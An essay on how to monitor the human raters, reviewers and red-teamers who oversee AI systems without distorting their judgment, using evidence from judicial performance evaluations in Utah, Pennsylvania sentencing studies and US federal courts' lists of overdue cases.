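# Monitoring the Human Overseers of AI Without Corrupting Their Judgment: Lessons from the Evaluation of Judges

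## Why overseers are monitored and how monitoring can distort their judgment

Companies that build AI systems and governments that regulate them depend on overseers, people whose judgment serves as a check on those systems. Overseers get tired, cut corners and have employers to please, so they need to be monitored too. But monitoring can distort their judgment, because people tend to supply whatever they know their evaluator counts. Courts have faced this problem for decades, since judges must answer for the quality of their work yet stay free to rule against the wishes of whoever evaluates it. American and European courts have tried surveys, quotas, bonuses and published lists of late cases, and their experience is relevant to monitoring AI overseers.

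### What overseers do

A rater scores, compares or labels AI outputs for training or evaluation. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes the routine on an OpenAI project with hundreds of contractors. The rater picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of the chatbot's replies. OpenAI uses the work to make ChatGPT less flattering, among other things. Some raters also write the standards. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese news feature, follows a worker on a project at Mercor, a company that supplies training data. Several hundred people on the project wrote sample questions, an ideal answer to each, and a long list of what made the answer ideal. Pay varies widely. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed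 survey of 160 US data workers, found a median of $15 an hour, while PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys.

Developers can use ratings to train AI systems or to measure how well they work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, raters choose between pairs of outputs. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that predicts which output raters would prefer, and then trains the chatbot to score well on it. The chatbot can therefore pick up habits that the raters share. Google, however, told the Guardian that its quality raters help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", a reply that Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reprints. Even then, bad ratings would mislead Google about how well its products work.

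A reviewer approves, corrects or overrides individual decisions or outputs, before or after they take effect. For example, a benefits officer might work through a queue of claims that a system has recommended refusing, or a doctor might check a diagnosis it has suggested. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so more and more organisations need reviewers. If a reviewer approves a bad decision, the claimant or patient suffers.

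A red-teamer looks for harmful or unsafe behaviour in an AI system. Most of the working day goes into attempts that fail, such as trick prompts, staged scenarios and variations on something that nearly worked before. When an attempt succeeds, the red-teamer reports the fault, and the developer decides whether to fix it, delay the release or accept it. Such a finding can be very bad news for the red-teamer's employer.

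### Why they need checking, and why the check is hard

Some overseers do not do the work. Contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that colleagues were regularly fired for having a chatbot do the job for them. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst one. These few anonymous accounts do not show how common such behavior is, but they make it hard to argue that trust alone is enough. Time pressure also leads well-meaning overseers to skip some of the work. One Google rater's time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, according to the Guardian reporting quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

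Other overseers lack the knowledge their tasks require. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of respondents reported regularly getting tasks they were not adequately trained for. This figure is self-reported, and nobody tested the quality of the workers' ratings.

Bias is harder to see from outside. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two sets of human ratings and found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the mean rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't show which majority was right, but it suggests that the verdict depends heavily on which raters are included.

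The last reason to monitor overseers is the risk of capture, in which their employer's interests sway their judgment. Most overseers are paid by the company whose product they judge, or by a contractor that wants to keep that company as a client. They can be captured without anyone giving an improper order, simply because they can guess which answers will make their own lives easier.

Most of the work overseers do has no right answers to mark it against, which rules out the obvious remedy for these problems. Software is the exception, 凤凰网 explains, because running code shows whether it works, whereas no objective test settles whether a financial analysis or advertising copy is good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that some tasks may have no single correct preference, because one user wants the detail that another finds tedious. Where a developer has a cheap, reliable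 test, it can train on the test and has little use for human raters, so human judgment is most in demand where it is hardest to mark.

Whoever checks raters' judgments has to compare them with a substitute for the correct answer, such as the same rater's answer last week or the majority view of other raters. Consistency over time is a poor guarantee of accuracy. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly reliable while measuring something other than what the developer asked for. Agreement between raters may also mislead, because stressful working conditions may push many raters the same way at once, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*.

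Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that rested raters prefer an accurate reply to a flattering one 60% of the time, and exhausted raters 45% of the time. If exhausted raters supply four labels in five, the pooled preference for accuracy is 48%, and a reward model fitted to those labels will favour flattery. Collecting ten times as many labels would only estimate the 48% more precisely. Comparing raters with one another would not expose the problem either, because most of them favour flattery. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet shown that this happens in practice, but they propose an audit to find out.

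### Why judges are a useful comparison

Judges also decide questions on which competent people differ. A higher court can overturn a ruling, but that supplies a more authoritative opinion and not an answer key. And judges have a long record of formal evaluation. Kalil, Cornett and Swearingen (2024), in *National Perspectives on Judicial Performance Evaluation*, date the first US programmes to the 1970s and count official ones in 16 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. When they surveyed judges in eight states, 63.6% agreed that evaluation made them more accountable to the public, and only 26.6% that it increased their independence. (Failing to increase independence is not the same as reducing it, so the second figure is less damning than it looks.)

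Decisional independence is the freedom to decide a case on its merits, without being swayed by fear of evaluators or hope of their favour. To protect it, courts try to separate accountability for conduct and method from accountability for outcomes. When evaluators assess conduct and method, they check whether the judge read the file, heard both sides, disclosed conflicts of interest, gave reasons and finished in reasonable time. When they assess outcomes, they look at who won.

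Geyh (2006), in *Rescuing Judicial Accountability from the Realm of Political Rhetoric*, argues that judges should be exposed to direct political sanction for deliberately usurping power, but not for honest mistakes about facts or law. Geyh would presume competence and honesty unless evidence from outside the decision suggests otherwise. Michigan's court rules make a similar separation. Under *Judicial Tenure Commission* (2026), the body that investigates judges may not act as an appeal court, though it may examine a decision while investigating misconduct. That exception is sensible, since a ruling can be so odd that it suggests the judge never opened the file, but it also means that accountability for decisions and accountability for conduct overlap somewhat.

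The same separation works for overseers of AI. A rater who pastes in a chatbot's answer has failed on conduct, while one who reads both replies carefully and prefers the unpopular one has done the job. The two are hard to tell apart. Cox reports that contractors who check other contractors on OpenAI projects look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very quick completion, but an honest rater who works fast and uses many dashes could fit that description. One internal document tells the checkers to weigh the overall pattern and not to explain their suspicions to the rater they suspect, because an explanation would help cheats to hide. That worry is reasonable, but withholding the explanation leaves an innocent rater with little to answer.

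The comparison with judges is weaker here because judges have more job security than some overseers of AI. A judge normally serves for a term of years or longer and publishes reasons. The Mercor worker's project in the Chinese feature paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. If a monitoring scheme distorts the decisions of people as well protected as judges, it will probably distort a contractor's at least as much. We can infer much less about contractors from a scheme that leaves judges unharmed, because it may still frighten someone who can lose the work overnight.

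### The multitask problem

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give economists' standard account of how measuring one part of a job can harm the rest. They consider a worker whose duties compete for the same time and attention. Incentive pay makes the worker try harder, but it also shifts effort towards whichever duty earns the money. If an employer can easily count volume but not assess quality, piece rates raise volume and lower quality.

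Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the algebra. With a single task, the best share of measured output to pay the worker is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2 c''}$$

where $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measure and $c''$ is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. Set $r$ and $c''$ to 1. A perfect measure then gives a share of 1, and a measure with a variance of 4 gives a share of 0.2. The worse the measure, the less should ride on it.

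An employer may need both quantity and quality from the same hours of work. If the worker merely divides attention between the two, both must be paid at the same rate, or the worker will neglect the one that pays less. A poor measure of quality therefore lowers the best rate for quantity too, even if the employer can count quantity accurately. If the employer can't measure quality at all, the best rate for both is zero, which means a fixed wage.

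The result assumes that people on a fixed wage will still do some work willingly. Most judges presumably would, but the contractor who picked replies at random apparently would not. A flat wage does not fix that, so somebody has to check conduct.

A manager could easily miss the damage, as a hypothetical example shows. A reviewer has 480 minutes a day to review files, one in ten of which is faulty. When management starts to reward the number of files closed, the reviewer goes from closing 60 a day to 80.

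| | 60 files a day | 80 files a day |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per file | 8 | 6 |
| Faulty files | 6 | 8 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| Faults caught | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Faults missed | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Output rises by a third, but missed faults more than double. Of the two extra misses, 0.4 come from reviewing more files and 1.6 from reviewing them faster. A manager would see an improvement by counting closed files and no change by counting caught faults, which stay at 4.8. Only someone who already knows which files are faulty can see the misses.

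The harm depends on what would have happened to the other 20 files. If they would have waited for a careful reviewer, the speed-up is plainly harmful. If they would have gone out unreviewed, their two faults would have gone out too, and the total is 3.2 at either pace. In that case, the faster pace adds only 20 more approvals, each of which somebody may mistake for a real check.

### Three ways judgment goes wrong

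Metric-chasing means changing one's work to improve a measured number rather than the thing the number stands for. The hurried reviewer does this within the rules, but Holmström also gives cases where people broke them. At Wells Fargo, a US bank that measured its branch managers' performance daily, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. In Atlanta, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test in 44 of 56 schools, where staff had corrected pupils' answers.

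Conformity means reporting what one expects others, or the evaluator, to say instead of one's own judgment. For example, a rater may think reply A is better but expect 70% of colleagues to choose B. If the rater is paid only for matching a randomly chosen colleague, choosing A has a 30% chance of earning the money and choosing B has a 70% chance. A single evaluator can also cause conformity. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2023) describes situations in which a perfectly rational but poorly informed principal rewards bad actions over good ones, so that stronger accountability makes the agent serve the principal worse. An overseer's evaluator is often poorly informed in this way, because the overseer knows the file while the evaluator knows only whether the answer looks familiar.

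Monitoring can also cause people to stop offering candid dissent, which is open disagreement with colleagues, superiors or the employer, stated with reasons. An overseer might go on rating honestly but never mention that the instructions are wrong or that a deadline makes careful work impossible. A later audit of the data might find a false answer that an overseer gave to conform, but the data would hold no trace of an objection that the overseer never raised.

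The evidence that AI overseers keep quiet is so far indirect. Raters who spoke to the Guardian and to Cox asked for anonymity, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe non-disclosure agreements as a barrier to speaking up. GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters for Google's Gemini, dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several had complained about pay, according to *New Report by AFP*. None of these people got into trouble for an unwelcome rating. But a worker who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after complaints about pay may well hesitate to complain about the product.

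### What to ask of any monitoring scheme

Which of these distortions a monitoring scheme produces, if any, depends a good deal on what the evaluator measures, who the evaluator is, who sees the result, what consequences it has, and what period the evaluation covers.

Overseers put their effort into what is measured and seek the approval of whoever evaluates them. Being evaluated by a manager with a product to launch therefore differs from being evaluated by an outside panel, even if both fill in the same form. Overseers can treat a score that only they see as advice, but if an employer or the voters see it too, they have a reason to manage it. They can also risk a poor score more easily if it leads to training than if it ends their contract.

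The period over which performance is measured is easy to overlook. People may shift work around a deadline to suit their targets. In Holmström's example, a salesperson who has already met the month's target, or has no hope of meeting it, holds back the remaining sales for next month. Results over short periods are also noisy. The careful reviewer in the example, who sees exactly six faulty files a day and has an independent 80% chance of spotting each, will catch four or fewer on about one day in three without working any differently.

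## US states: judges rated by the people who appear before them

Official programmes in the United States rely heavily on surveys of people who have dealt with the judge in court. Most respondents are lawyers, but many programmes also survey jurors, court staff and the parties. Unlike most other evaluators, respondents have seen the judge at work, but some have just lost a case before that judge, which may bias their ratings.

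Kalil and colleagues explain that all the programmes aim to help judges improve, and some have no other aim. Others also inform the public or elected officials, or advise the voters or state legislature deciding whether a judge stays in office. Montana was setting up a programme in August 2026, when its director flew in to watch Utah's commission, according to the Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Utah is a good state to follow through a whole cycle because it gives judges private advice mid-term and voters a public report near the end of the term.

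### One cycle in Utah

Utah's governor appoints most of the state's judges, and voters later decide in a retention vote whether each one stays. The judge has no opponent and may not campaign. Most judges face a retention election every six years, and Supreme Court justices every ten.

Judges used to run Utah's judicial evaluations. According to *Judicial Performance Evaluation in Utah* (Gill and Oganesyan, 2015), 12 of the 13 members of the council in charge were judges, and the council relied mainly on a survey of lawyers. In 2008 the legislature gave the job to a new Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission. The governor, the Supreme Court and the leaders of the legislature now appoint four members each, and the director of the state's criminal justice commission fills the thirteenth seat. Sitting judges and legislators may not serve.

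The Utah Legislature's *Judicial Performance Evaluation Amendments* (2026), in force since May, sets out the current procedure. An outside contractor surveys jurors, court staff, lawyers who have appeared before the judge and, where practical, the parties, whom the legislature added in 2026. Jurors get the survey within 30 days of the verdict and parties within 90 days of the end of the case. Respondents rate the judge's legal competence, impartiality, communication, temperament and administrative capacity, though only lawyers in good standing may rate legal competence. Their answers are confidential, and the judge sees the results in a form that doesn't identify them.

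At least four volunteers also watch the judge in court, unannounced, and compare what they see with 20 criteria, including tone, neutrality and whether people got a chance to speak, as Gill and Oganesyan describe. These observers have no stake in the case, so they are better placed than a losing lawyer to assess the judge's behavior separately from the outcome.

Utah's commission also considers the judge's disciplinary record, comments from the public and earlier evaluations. Some states also have evaluators read a sample of the judge's written decisions. Utah's law does not list such a review, but the commission may add other factors by rule.

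To pass, a judge needs an average of at least 65% in every survey category and no more than one public sanction from the Supreme Court during the current term. (On a one-to-five scale, 65% of the way up is 3.6, the same minimum as in 2014.) Appellate judges now have deadlines as well. A Supreme Court justice must circulate at least three-quarters of opinions to the other justices within 150 days, and all of them within a year. The 150-day target could encourage metric-chasing, since a justice who is short of time can meet it by circulating a thin draft on day 149.

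The commission presumes that a judge who passes has performed adequately and that a judge who fails has not. It can depart from this presumption only on substantial evidence, and must explain why in detail. It needs at least six votes to reach a finding either way. Members vote in a public meeting, but the commission keeps each member's vote secret. A member who is a lawyer may vote on a judge they appear before, after telling the other members that they do.

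Most judges are evaluated twice in a term, in the third and fifth years. The midterm report is meant to help the judge improve, and it goes to the judge, the presiding judge of the district and the Judicial Council, which governs the courts. The later report goes to voters. A judge who has failed a standard has the right to appear and speak to the commission before it votes.

In 2026 all 13 commissioners voted against Trent Nelson, who hears low-level misdemeanours in Weber County. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Only one Utah judge on this year’s ballot received a negative review* (2026) reports that Nelson scored below the minimum for legal ability, integrity, temperament and procedural fairness, and that some respondents found him impatient and demeaning. Nelson thanked the commission for the feedback in a written response, but pointed out that the courtroom observers had been "universally positive".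 Both groups may have been describing what they saw. An observer sits through a few hearings, while a local lawyer may have seen dozens and may also hold a grudge.

Nelson was the first judge in a decade to stay on the ballot after a negative recommendation. *Despite being targeted by conservatives, voters keep Utah Justice Jill Pohlman* (Gehrke, 2026) reports that he was losing by 54% to 46% in the early returns, while all 56 judges the commission had recommended were winning. But voters do not always follow the commission. In 2016 they kept Judge Su Chon even though the commission had voted 7–2 against her.

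Most judges with a bad report leave before voters can read it. Utah Business' *Utah Judges’ Evaluation open to public for 2020 election* explains that judges see their results before deciding whether to stand for retention, and that the commission does not publish the results of those who resign or retire. In the 2022 cycle, the commission completed reports on 72 judges, and voters kept all 63 who went on the ballot, according to the Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission's *2023 Report to the Community* (2023). Some of the other nine would presumably have retired anyway. The arrangement spares judges public humiliation and probably leads some weak ones to leave voluntarily. But the public never learns what was wrong, and the published reports look better than the full set.

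This quiet exit also makes it hard to tell whether evaluation improves judging. In a release carried by Utah Business, the commission's director, Mary-Margaret Pingree, said that average scores had risen since 2012 and that judges who went through several cycles had improved markedly. But the average can rise without any judge improving. If nine judges score 4.4 and a tenth scores 3.4, the average is 4.3, and it rises to 4.4 when the tenth retires. Comparing the same judges over time helps, but judges who get worse are the most likely to drop out of that comparison too. A judge can also raise a survey score by being more patient with everyone, which is a real improvement, or by being more accommodating to the lawyers who fill in the survey.

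### What the judges think of it

Kalil and colleagues work at the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System (IAALS), a research organisation at the University of Denver. Between December 2021 and February 2022 they sent a survey to 1,793 judges in eight states, and 658 replied. Response rates ran from 6.7% in Massachusetts to 49.2% in Utah, but the researchers did not know which state another 107 respondents came from. If all 107 were from Massachusetts, its rate would be 36%, so its judges may have been more interested than they appear.

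Kalil and colleagues published the results in July 2024. They report that 68.1% of judges were satisfied with the process and 72.1% had found it useful for their professional development. But 58.7% had specific concerns about it, and only about a quarter thought it increased their independence.

In written comments, judges called the process "dreaded" and "degrading", and some feared for their livelihoods. One wrote that anonymous surveys produce judges who rule "based on concerns over the judicial evaluation process". In states where the legislature uses the evaluations to decide on reappointment, judges worried that legislators would politicise the results.

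These comments come from judges who chose to write, and negative ones outnumbered positive ones by more than two to one. They are good evidence that some judges are afraid, but much weaker evidence that any judge has decided a case differently. Esterling and Sampson asked Utah judges about this more directly in a 1998 study, summarised by Gill and Oganesyan. Half of those interviewed thought evaluation undermined their independence, but only 5.9% said it affected their sentencing. At the time, Utah's evaluations relied mostly on lawyers' opinions, and the judges' complaints helped bring about the 2008 reform.

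The judges in the IAALS survey also said which kinds of feedback they found helpful. Each percentage covers only judges in states that use the method.

| Source of feedback | Judges who found it helpful |
|---|---|
| Surveys of jurors | 94.5% |
| Surveys of court staff | 90.6% |
| Courtroom observers | 86.6% |
| Review of written orders and opinions | 84.2% |
| Surveys of attorneys | 83.9% |
| Case management data | 77.5% |
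| Surveys of litigants | 72.6% |
| Public hearings | 44.0% |

Judges reasonably prefer feedback from people who have no stake in the result, but that preference does not show whose feedback is accurate. Jurors see judges on their best behaviour and may be in awe of them. Litigants are often angry, but they are also the people an impatient judge hurts, and a programme that surveyed only jurors and staff might miss that harm.

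Many of the complaints were about small samples. Several judges said that unhappy people are the most likely to respond, and one reported seeing lawyers conspire, apparently successfully, to get a judge a negative recommendation by submitting similar comments. In a hypothetical survey where 24 honest respondents give a judge an average of 4.2 out of 5, six hostile lawyers who all answer 1 would pull the average down to 3.56, just below Utah's minimum. With 100 honest respondents, it would take 24 hostile lawyers to pull the average below the minimum.

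Anonymity makes such attacks easier, but a lawyer who has to appear before the same judge next month is unlikely to be candid without it. Some of the judges suggested checking that respondents had appeared before them. An outside contractor can do that without telling the judge who the respondents are, and Utah's law already limits the lawyers in the sample to those who have appeared as counsel. This check excludes people who never appeared before the judge, but those who did can still lie.

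AI companies would face a similar problem if they asked product teams to rate the red-teamers who had delayed their releases. The product teams would know the work well but have good reason to resent it.

The right to respond is less useful than it sounds. Several judges told IAALS that they could not challenge criticism "without it reflecting poorly on them", and a 2026 Colorado evaluation makes this fear look plausible. Law Week Colorado's *Judicial performance evaluations released* reports that commissioners faulted Judge Alexander for being reluctant to accept responsibility and for attributing some of the concerns to outside circumstances or other people. The commissioners may well have been right, but a judge whose problems really did come from outside circumstances would say the same thing. A commission that rewards judges for accepting blame will therefore discourage sound objections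 as well as excuses.

### One general impression

The survey is meant to show voters which judges are good and what each is good at. Gill and Oganesyan looked at how the answers varied in the results for the 71 judges who stood for retention in 2012 and 2014, and found that the survey did neither very well.

Lawyers gave nearly every judge high marks, and no judge fell below the minimum in either year. When asked to pick adjectives from a list, respondents chose each positive one between 20% and 43% of the time and each negative one between 1% and 5% of the time. Answers to questions within one category, such as legal ability, correlated no more strongly with one another than with answers in other categories. Gill and Oganesyan see strong evidence of a halo effect, in which respondents form one overall impression of a judge and answer every question to match it.

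If the halo effect persists, a judge who fails in four categories, as Nelson did, may have failed all four because of one bad general impression. The commission's unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 13 members looked at the same survey. The verdict on Nelson could still be right, since a bad general impression can have good causes. But the separate scores give him little idea of what to change, and they make the evaluation look more detailed to voters than it is.

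Some findings depend less on impressions. In the 2026 Colorado evaluations, a commission decided unanimously that a judge named Boyce did not meet the standard, citing late orders, improper involvement in plea negotiations and instances of disregarding established law. Boyce admitted shortcomings and asked voters for another chance. An outsider could check most of those criticisms against the court file, and Boyce could have used it to rebut any that were false.

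Gill and Oganesyan thought that written comments and courtroom observation might distinguish judges better than the ratings do. Their paper was preliminary, and the commission has since rewritten its categories, so the survey may work better today. Still, the problem is probably general. Anyone who asks people to score a reviewer or a rater on five qualities should check whether the five sets of scores ever diverge, because if they don't, the form is in effect measuring only one thing.

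### Bias against women and minority judges

A general impression can easily reflect prejudice. One female judge told IAALS that she gets remarks about her appearance and about whether she is "acting nice enough", which she knows male judges would not receive. A judge of colour described offensive comments about race.

Showing that scores are biased is harder than collecting such remarks, because a lower score could reflect worse work. Joyce Sterling's 1993 study of attitudes towards women judges in Colorado partly avoided the problem by comparing male and female attorneys. It found that male attorneys were harsher on women judges. If two groups of lawyers have seen the same judges and only one of them marks the women down, the judges' work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. (It could still be part of it, if male and female lawyers bring different kinds of cases.)

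Rebecca Gill, Sylvia Lazos and Mallory Waters used a survey of attorneys in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, to test whether objective measures of performance could account for differences in judges' scores. In *Are Judicial Performance Evaluations Fair to Women and Minorities?* (2011), they found that women and minority judges scored consistently and significantly lower than male and white judges even after accounting for those measures. The weakness of this design is that researchers, like evaluators, have no definitive measure of good judging. They have to control for imperfect substitutes, and something they failed to measure could explain part of the gap.

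The Utah study had the same limitation. Gill and Oganesyan used the prestige of the judge's law school, years on the bench and newspaper coverage as rough indicators of quality. They found that women did worse on some measures, including communication, administrative capacity, and professionalism and temperament. But only 16 of the 71 judges were women, and only two were non-white, so the study provided little evidence about race.

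Knowlton and Reddick's *Leveling the Playing Field*, an IAALS study of four states with long-standing programmes, had more reassuring results. Judges generally received high marks, and women and minority judges scored lower in only a few areas. The four studies differ on how widespread the gap is, and survey quality may explain some of the difference. None found a gap in favour of women or minority judges.

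A small gap in scores can matter even if nearly every judge passes. According to the commission's 2023 report, Utah judges with higher scores received a larger share of "yes" votes. A judge who expects to be marked down for sternness also has a reason to be less stern, whether or not the case calls for leniency. This pressure to conform would fall more heavily on some judges than on others.

Jennifer Elek and David Rottman, researchers at the National Center for State Courts, have proposed ways to reduce the bias. They would replace vague questions about a judge's qualities with questions about specific behaviour. A respondent can say whether the judge explained the ruling without having to assess the judge's temperament. Elek and Rottman also recommend structured free recall, in which respondents, before scoring, write down particular good and bad things they saw the judge do. With these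 facts to draw on, respondents may rely less on stereotypes. Finally, they would combine surveys with other evidence, such as systematic courtroom observation.

The advice is sensible and easy to follow, but its effect is limited. A lawyer can still recall selectively, or interrupt less often before a male judge than a female one and then blame her for losing control of the hearing. As a further safeguard, Utah requires the commission's director to withhold any response that would be unlawful as a ground for an employment decision, such as a racist one. But the director can't recognise bias when a lawyer marks 2 instead of 4 and writes no comment.

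### Who controls the evaluation

Recent arguments in Utah have been more about who should evaluate judges than about survey design. The state's courts have ruled against the Republican-controlled legislature in several prominent cases, including ones on electoral districts and abortion. In 2025 Representative Karianne Lisonbee, a Republican, sponsored HB 512, which would have had a panel of legislators rate judges and put its view on the ballot. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) described it as part of a package of bills to clamp down on the courts. Another bill would have required judges to win 67% of the vote to keep their jobs, and a third would have made the chief justice seek reappointment every four years.

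HB 512 would have kept the existing commission. But as the Standard-Examiner's *Despite experts’ warnings, bill to give Utah lawmakers a say* points out, the commission publishes its findings on a website and in a voter pamphlet, not on the ballot. A voter who had read neither the website nor the pamphlet would have seen only the legislators' opinion.

Supporters of more outside control have a case, because the commission endorses nearly every judge who reaches the ballot, the worst evaluations usually stay private, and the survey has not distinguished well between judges. In 2026, state auditors concluded more broadly that the judiciary had put independence ahead of accountability. They recommended that lawmakers consider adding members of the legislative and executive branches to help oversee the courts, according to KSL's *Auditors say Utah courts need more oversight, accountability*.

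The Utah State Bar, which represents the state's lawyers, was particularly concerned about HB 512. Utah Policy's *Utah State Bar urges public to rely on Judicial Performance Evaluations* reports that the Bar has urged voters to rely on the existing commission, which it regards as independent and objective, and whose members come from all three branches. The Bar has its own interests here, since its members appear before these judges and fill in the surveys. But its objection to HB 512 is sound even if one doesn't trust the Bar, because the legislators on the panel would have been rating judges who had ruled on their laws and would do so again. A more careful questionnaire would not have removed that conflict of interest.

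The bill's backers withdrew it. A year later Lisonbee was the House sponsor and Senator Brady Brammer the chief sponsor of SB 233, the law that now governs the cycle. This time, according to IAALS, a legislator who wanted to change the law invited the commission to propose its own revisions, and the commission drew on IAALS's *Recommendations for Modernizing Judicial Performance Evaluation*. The new law updated the qualities on which respondents rate judges and allowed more open-ended questions. The commission is also testing whether it can get reliable answers from people who represent themselves in court, whom a survey of lawyers misses.

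Before the Utah Legislature amended it, the sponsors' bill would also have allowed a judge's public report to include the number of times a higher court had overturned the judge for abuse of discretion. An appeal court uses that standard for decisions on which the trial judge has some latitude, such as whether to admit a piece of evidence or delay a trial. It overturns such a decision only if the judge went beyond the range of acceptable choices, not merely because it would have decided differently. A reversal on this ground is therefore a more serious criticism than an ordinary disagreement about the law, which is the best argument for counting it.

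A bare count of such reversals would still mislead, because it ignores how many rulings were appealed. A judge with two in 40 appealed rulings would look worse than a judge with one in eight, despite having a lower reversal rate (5% against 12.5%). With numbers this small, a single unusual case could change either judge's ranking. Counting could also affect the rulings themselves, because a judge who wanted a clean record could choose whatever the appeal court was least likely to overturn, even where the law deliberately leaves room for judgment.

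In the final law, the legislature replaced the count with a study. The commission had to examine whether evaluations should include abuse-of-discretion reversals and report to lawmakers by 1 November 2026. At its August meeting, a new member, Fred Voros, explained the different standards that appeal courts apply, and the commission then discussed arguments on both sides. It planned to gather trial judges' views that month, write a draft in September and finish the report in October. It is good practice to ask the people being evaluated about a measure before adopting it, since they are likely to know how someone could game it.

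In the 2026 election, Republicans and conservative campaigners tried more directly to punish a judge for rulings. They urged voters to remove Justice Jill Pohlman after the Utah Supreme Court blocked the repeal of a ban on gerrymandering and upheld an order suspending a near-total abortion ban. The commission had recommended keeping Pohlman, and in the early returns close to 80% of voters voted to keep her, Gehrke reports. The recommendation may have helped, but how much is unclear, because Utah voters nearly always keep their judges.

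### Sentencing before an election

Elections can influence judges' decisions even when the judge survives, as Pohlman did. A judge who will probably win may still take precautions, and these can affect people who never hear about the campaign.

Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon looked for this effect in *Accountability and Coercion* (2004). They reasoned that voters know little about most of a judge's work, so a single publicised case can decide what they think of the judge. Voters are also more likely to notice an overly light sentence than an overly heavy one. If an offender released after a lenient sentence commits another crime, it may make the news, but hardly anyone hears about a prisoner who served two years too many. Huber and Gordon therefore expected judges who want to stay in office to become harsher as an election approaches, even if voters don't want harsher sentences overall.

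To test this, Huber and Gordon examined 22,095 criminal cases from Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Trial judges there serve ten-year terms and then face a retention vote, much as Utah's judges do. Huber and Gordon found that judges gave longer sentences as their next election came nearer, and further tests favoured their explanation over the alternatives. They attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment in these cases to the electoral cycle.

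The harm arises when evaluators can see one kind of mistake more easily than another. Pennsylvania's voters could spot overly lenient sentences more easily than overly harsh ones, and judges became harsher without voters telling them to. Overseers of AI may face a similar imbalance in either direction. If a company hears about every harmless output that a reviewer blocks but seldom learns of the harmful ones that got through, its reviewers have a reason to become more permissive as their contracts come up for renewal.

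A published evaluation might weaken the effect by giving voters something to go on besides the latest notorious case. Huber and Gordon did not test that, and asking judges would not settle it. The extra imprisonment averages 30 to 45 days per case across all 22,095 cases. A judge could add that much to a sentence without noticing, and sincerely tell a researcher that the election had made no difference.

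## US federal courts: publishing each judge's overdue cases

Unlike Pennsylvania's judges, who could lose an election, federal judges hold office for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, and Congress may not cut their pay. If publishing a list of their late work changes how they behave, the reason is probably mainly concern for their reputation, rather than dismissal or money. Petkun (2026), in *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance*, calls federal judges "an especially hard test case" for reforms that rely on incentives.

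Judges with life tenure still face some pressures. Some trial judges hope for promotion to an appeals court, and a chief judge can take work away from a slow colleague. In 2017 a chief judge in Mississippi temporarily stopped assigning new civil cases to a judge who had more than 50 overdue motions. But such steps are unusual, and the law sets no penalty for appearing on the list.

### How the list works

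The list came out of a campaign against slow and expensive lawsuits. According to *Nudges for Judges* (Petkun 2021), an early draft of the same research, a task force of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, wanted quarterly reports on motions that judges had left undecided for more than 30, 60 and 90 days. (A motion is a request for a ruling, such as an order to hand over documents.) Joe Biden, then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had commissioned the task force's report and sponsored the bill that followed. James Oakes, chief judge of a federal appeals court, had complained that blaming judges for the delays was "a bad rap". Congress passed the bill as the Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990, which required reports only twice a year, on motions undecided for more than six months. Most of the Act expired in 1997, but Congress kept the reports.

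The courts' Administrative Office counts each judge's overdue cases on 31 March and 30 September. It publishes the number of motions pending for more than six months and civil cases pending for more than three years, along with some overdue trials and appeals. A longer report identifies each late motion and gives a coded reason for the delay. The September 2011 edition, U.S. Courts' *CJRA Table 8* (2012), is 1,910 pages long. It lists a motion in a lawsuit against the retirement plan of Washington's transit authority that was three and a half years past its deadline, with the reason given as "Opinion/Decision in Draft".

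Unlike Croatia's annual case quotas, the list counts only what is late on the day of the count. A motion that a judge decides on 30 March does not appear, even if it had waited a year.

The deadline therefore depends heavily on the filing date. Suja Thomas gives an example in *Take Down the List* (2018), a review on the legal website Jotwell. A motion starts to count as pending 30 days after filing, so a judge has 214 days from filing before it is overdue. For a motion filed on 29 August 2011, that period ended on 30 March 2012, the day before the count, so the judge had to decide it by 31 March to keep it off the list. For a motion filed two days later, on 31 August, the period ended on 1 April, the day after the count, so the judge had six more months, until 30 September 2012.

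Journalists help publicize these tables. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s federal judges slash motions backlog, with a little outside help* (2024) reported that the overdue motions in Colorado's federal trial court fell from 235 to 70 between the lists for September 2023 and March 2024. A handful of judges had accounted for most of the 235. As the headline suggests, the court also had outside help, so publicity can't explain the whole fall.

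Nationally, the totals have barely moved in recent years.

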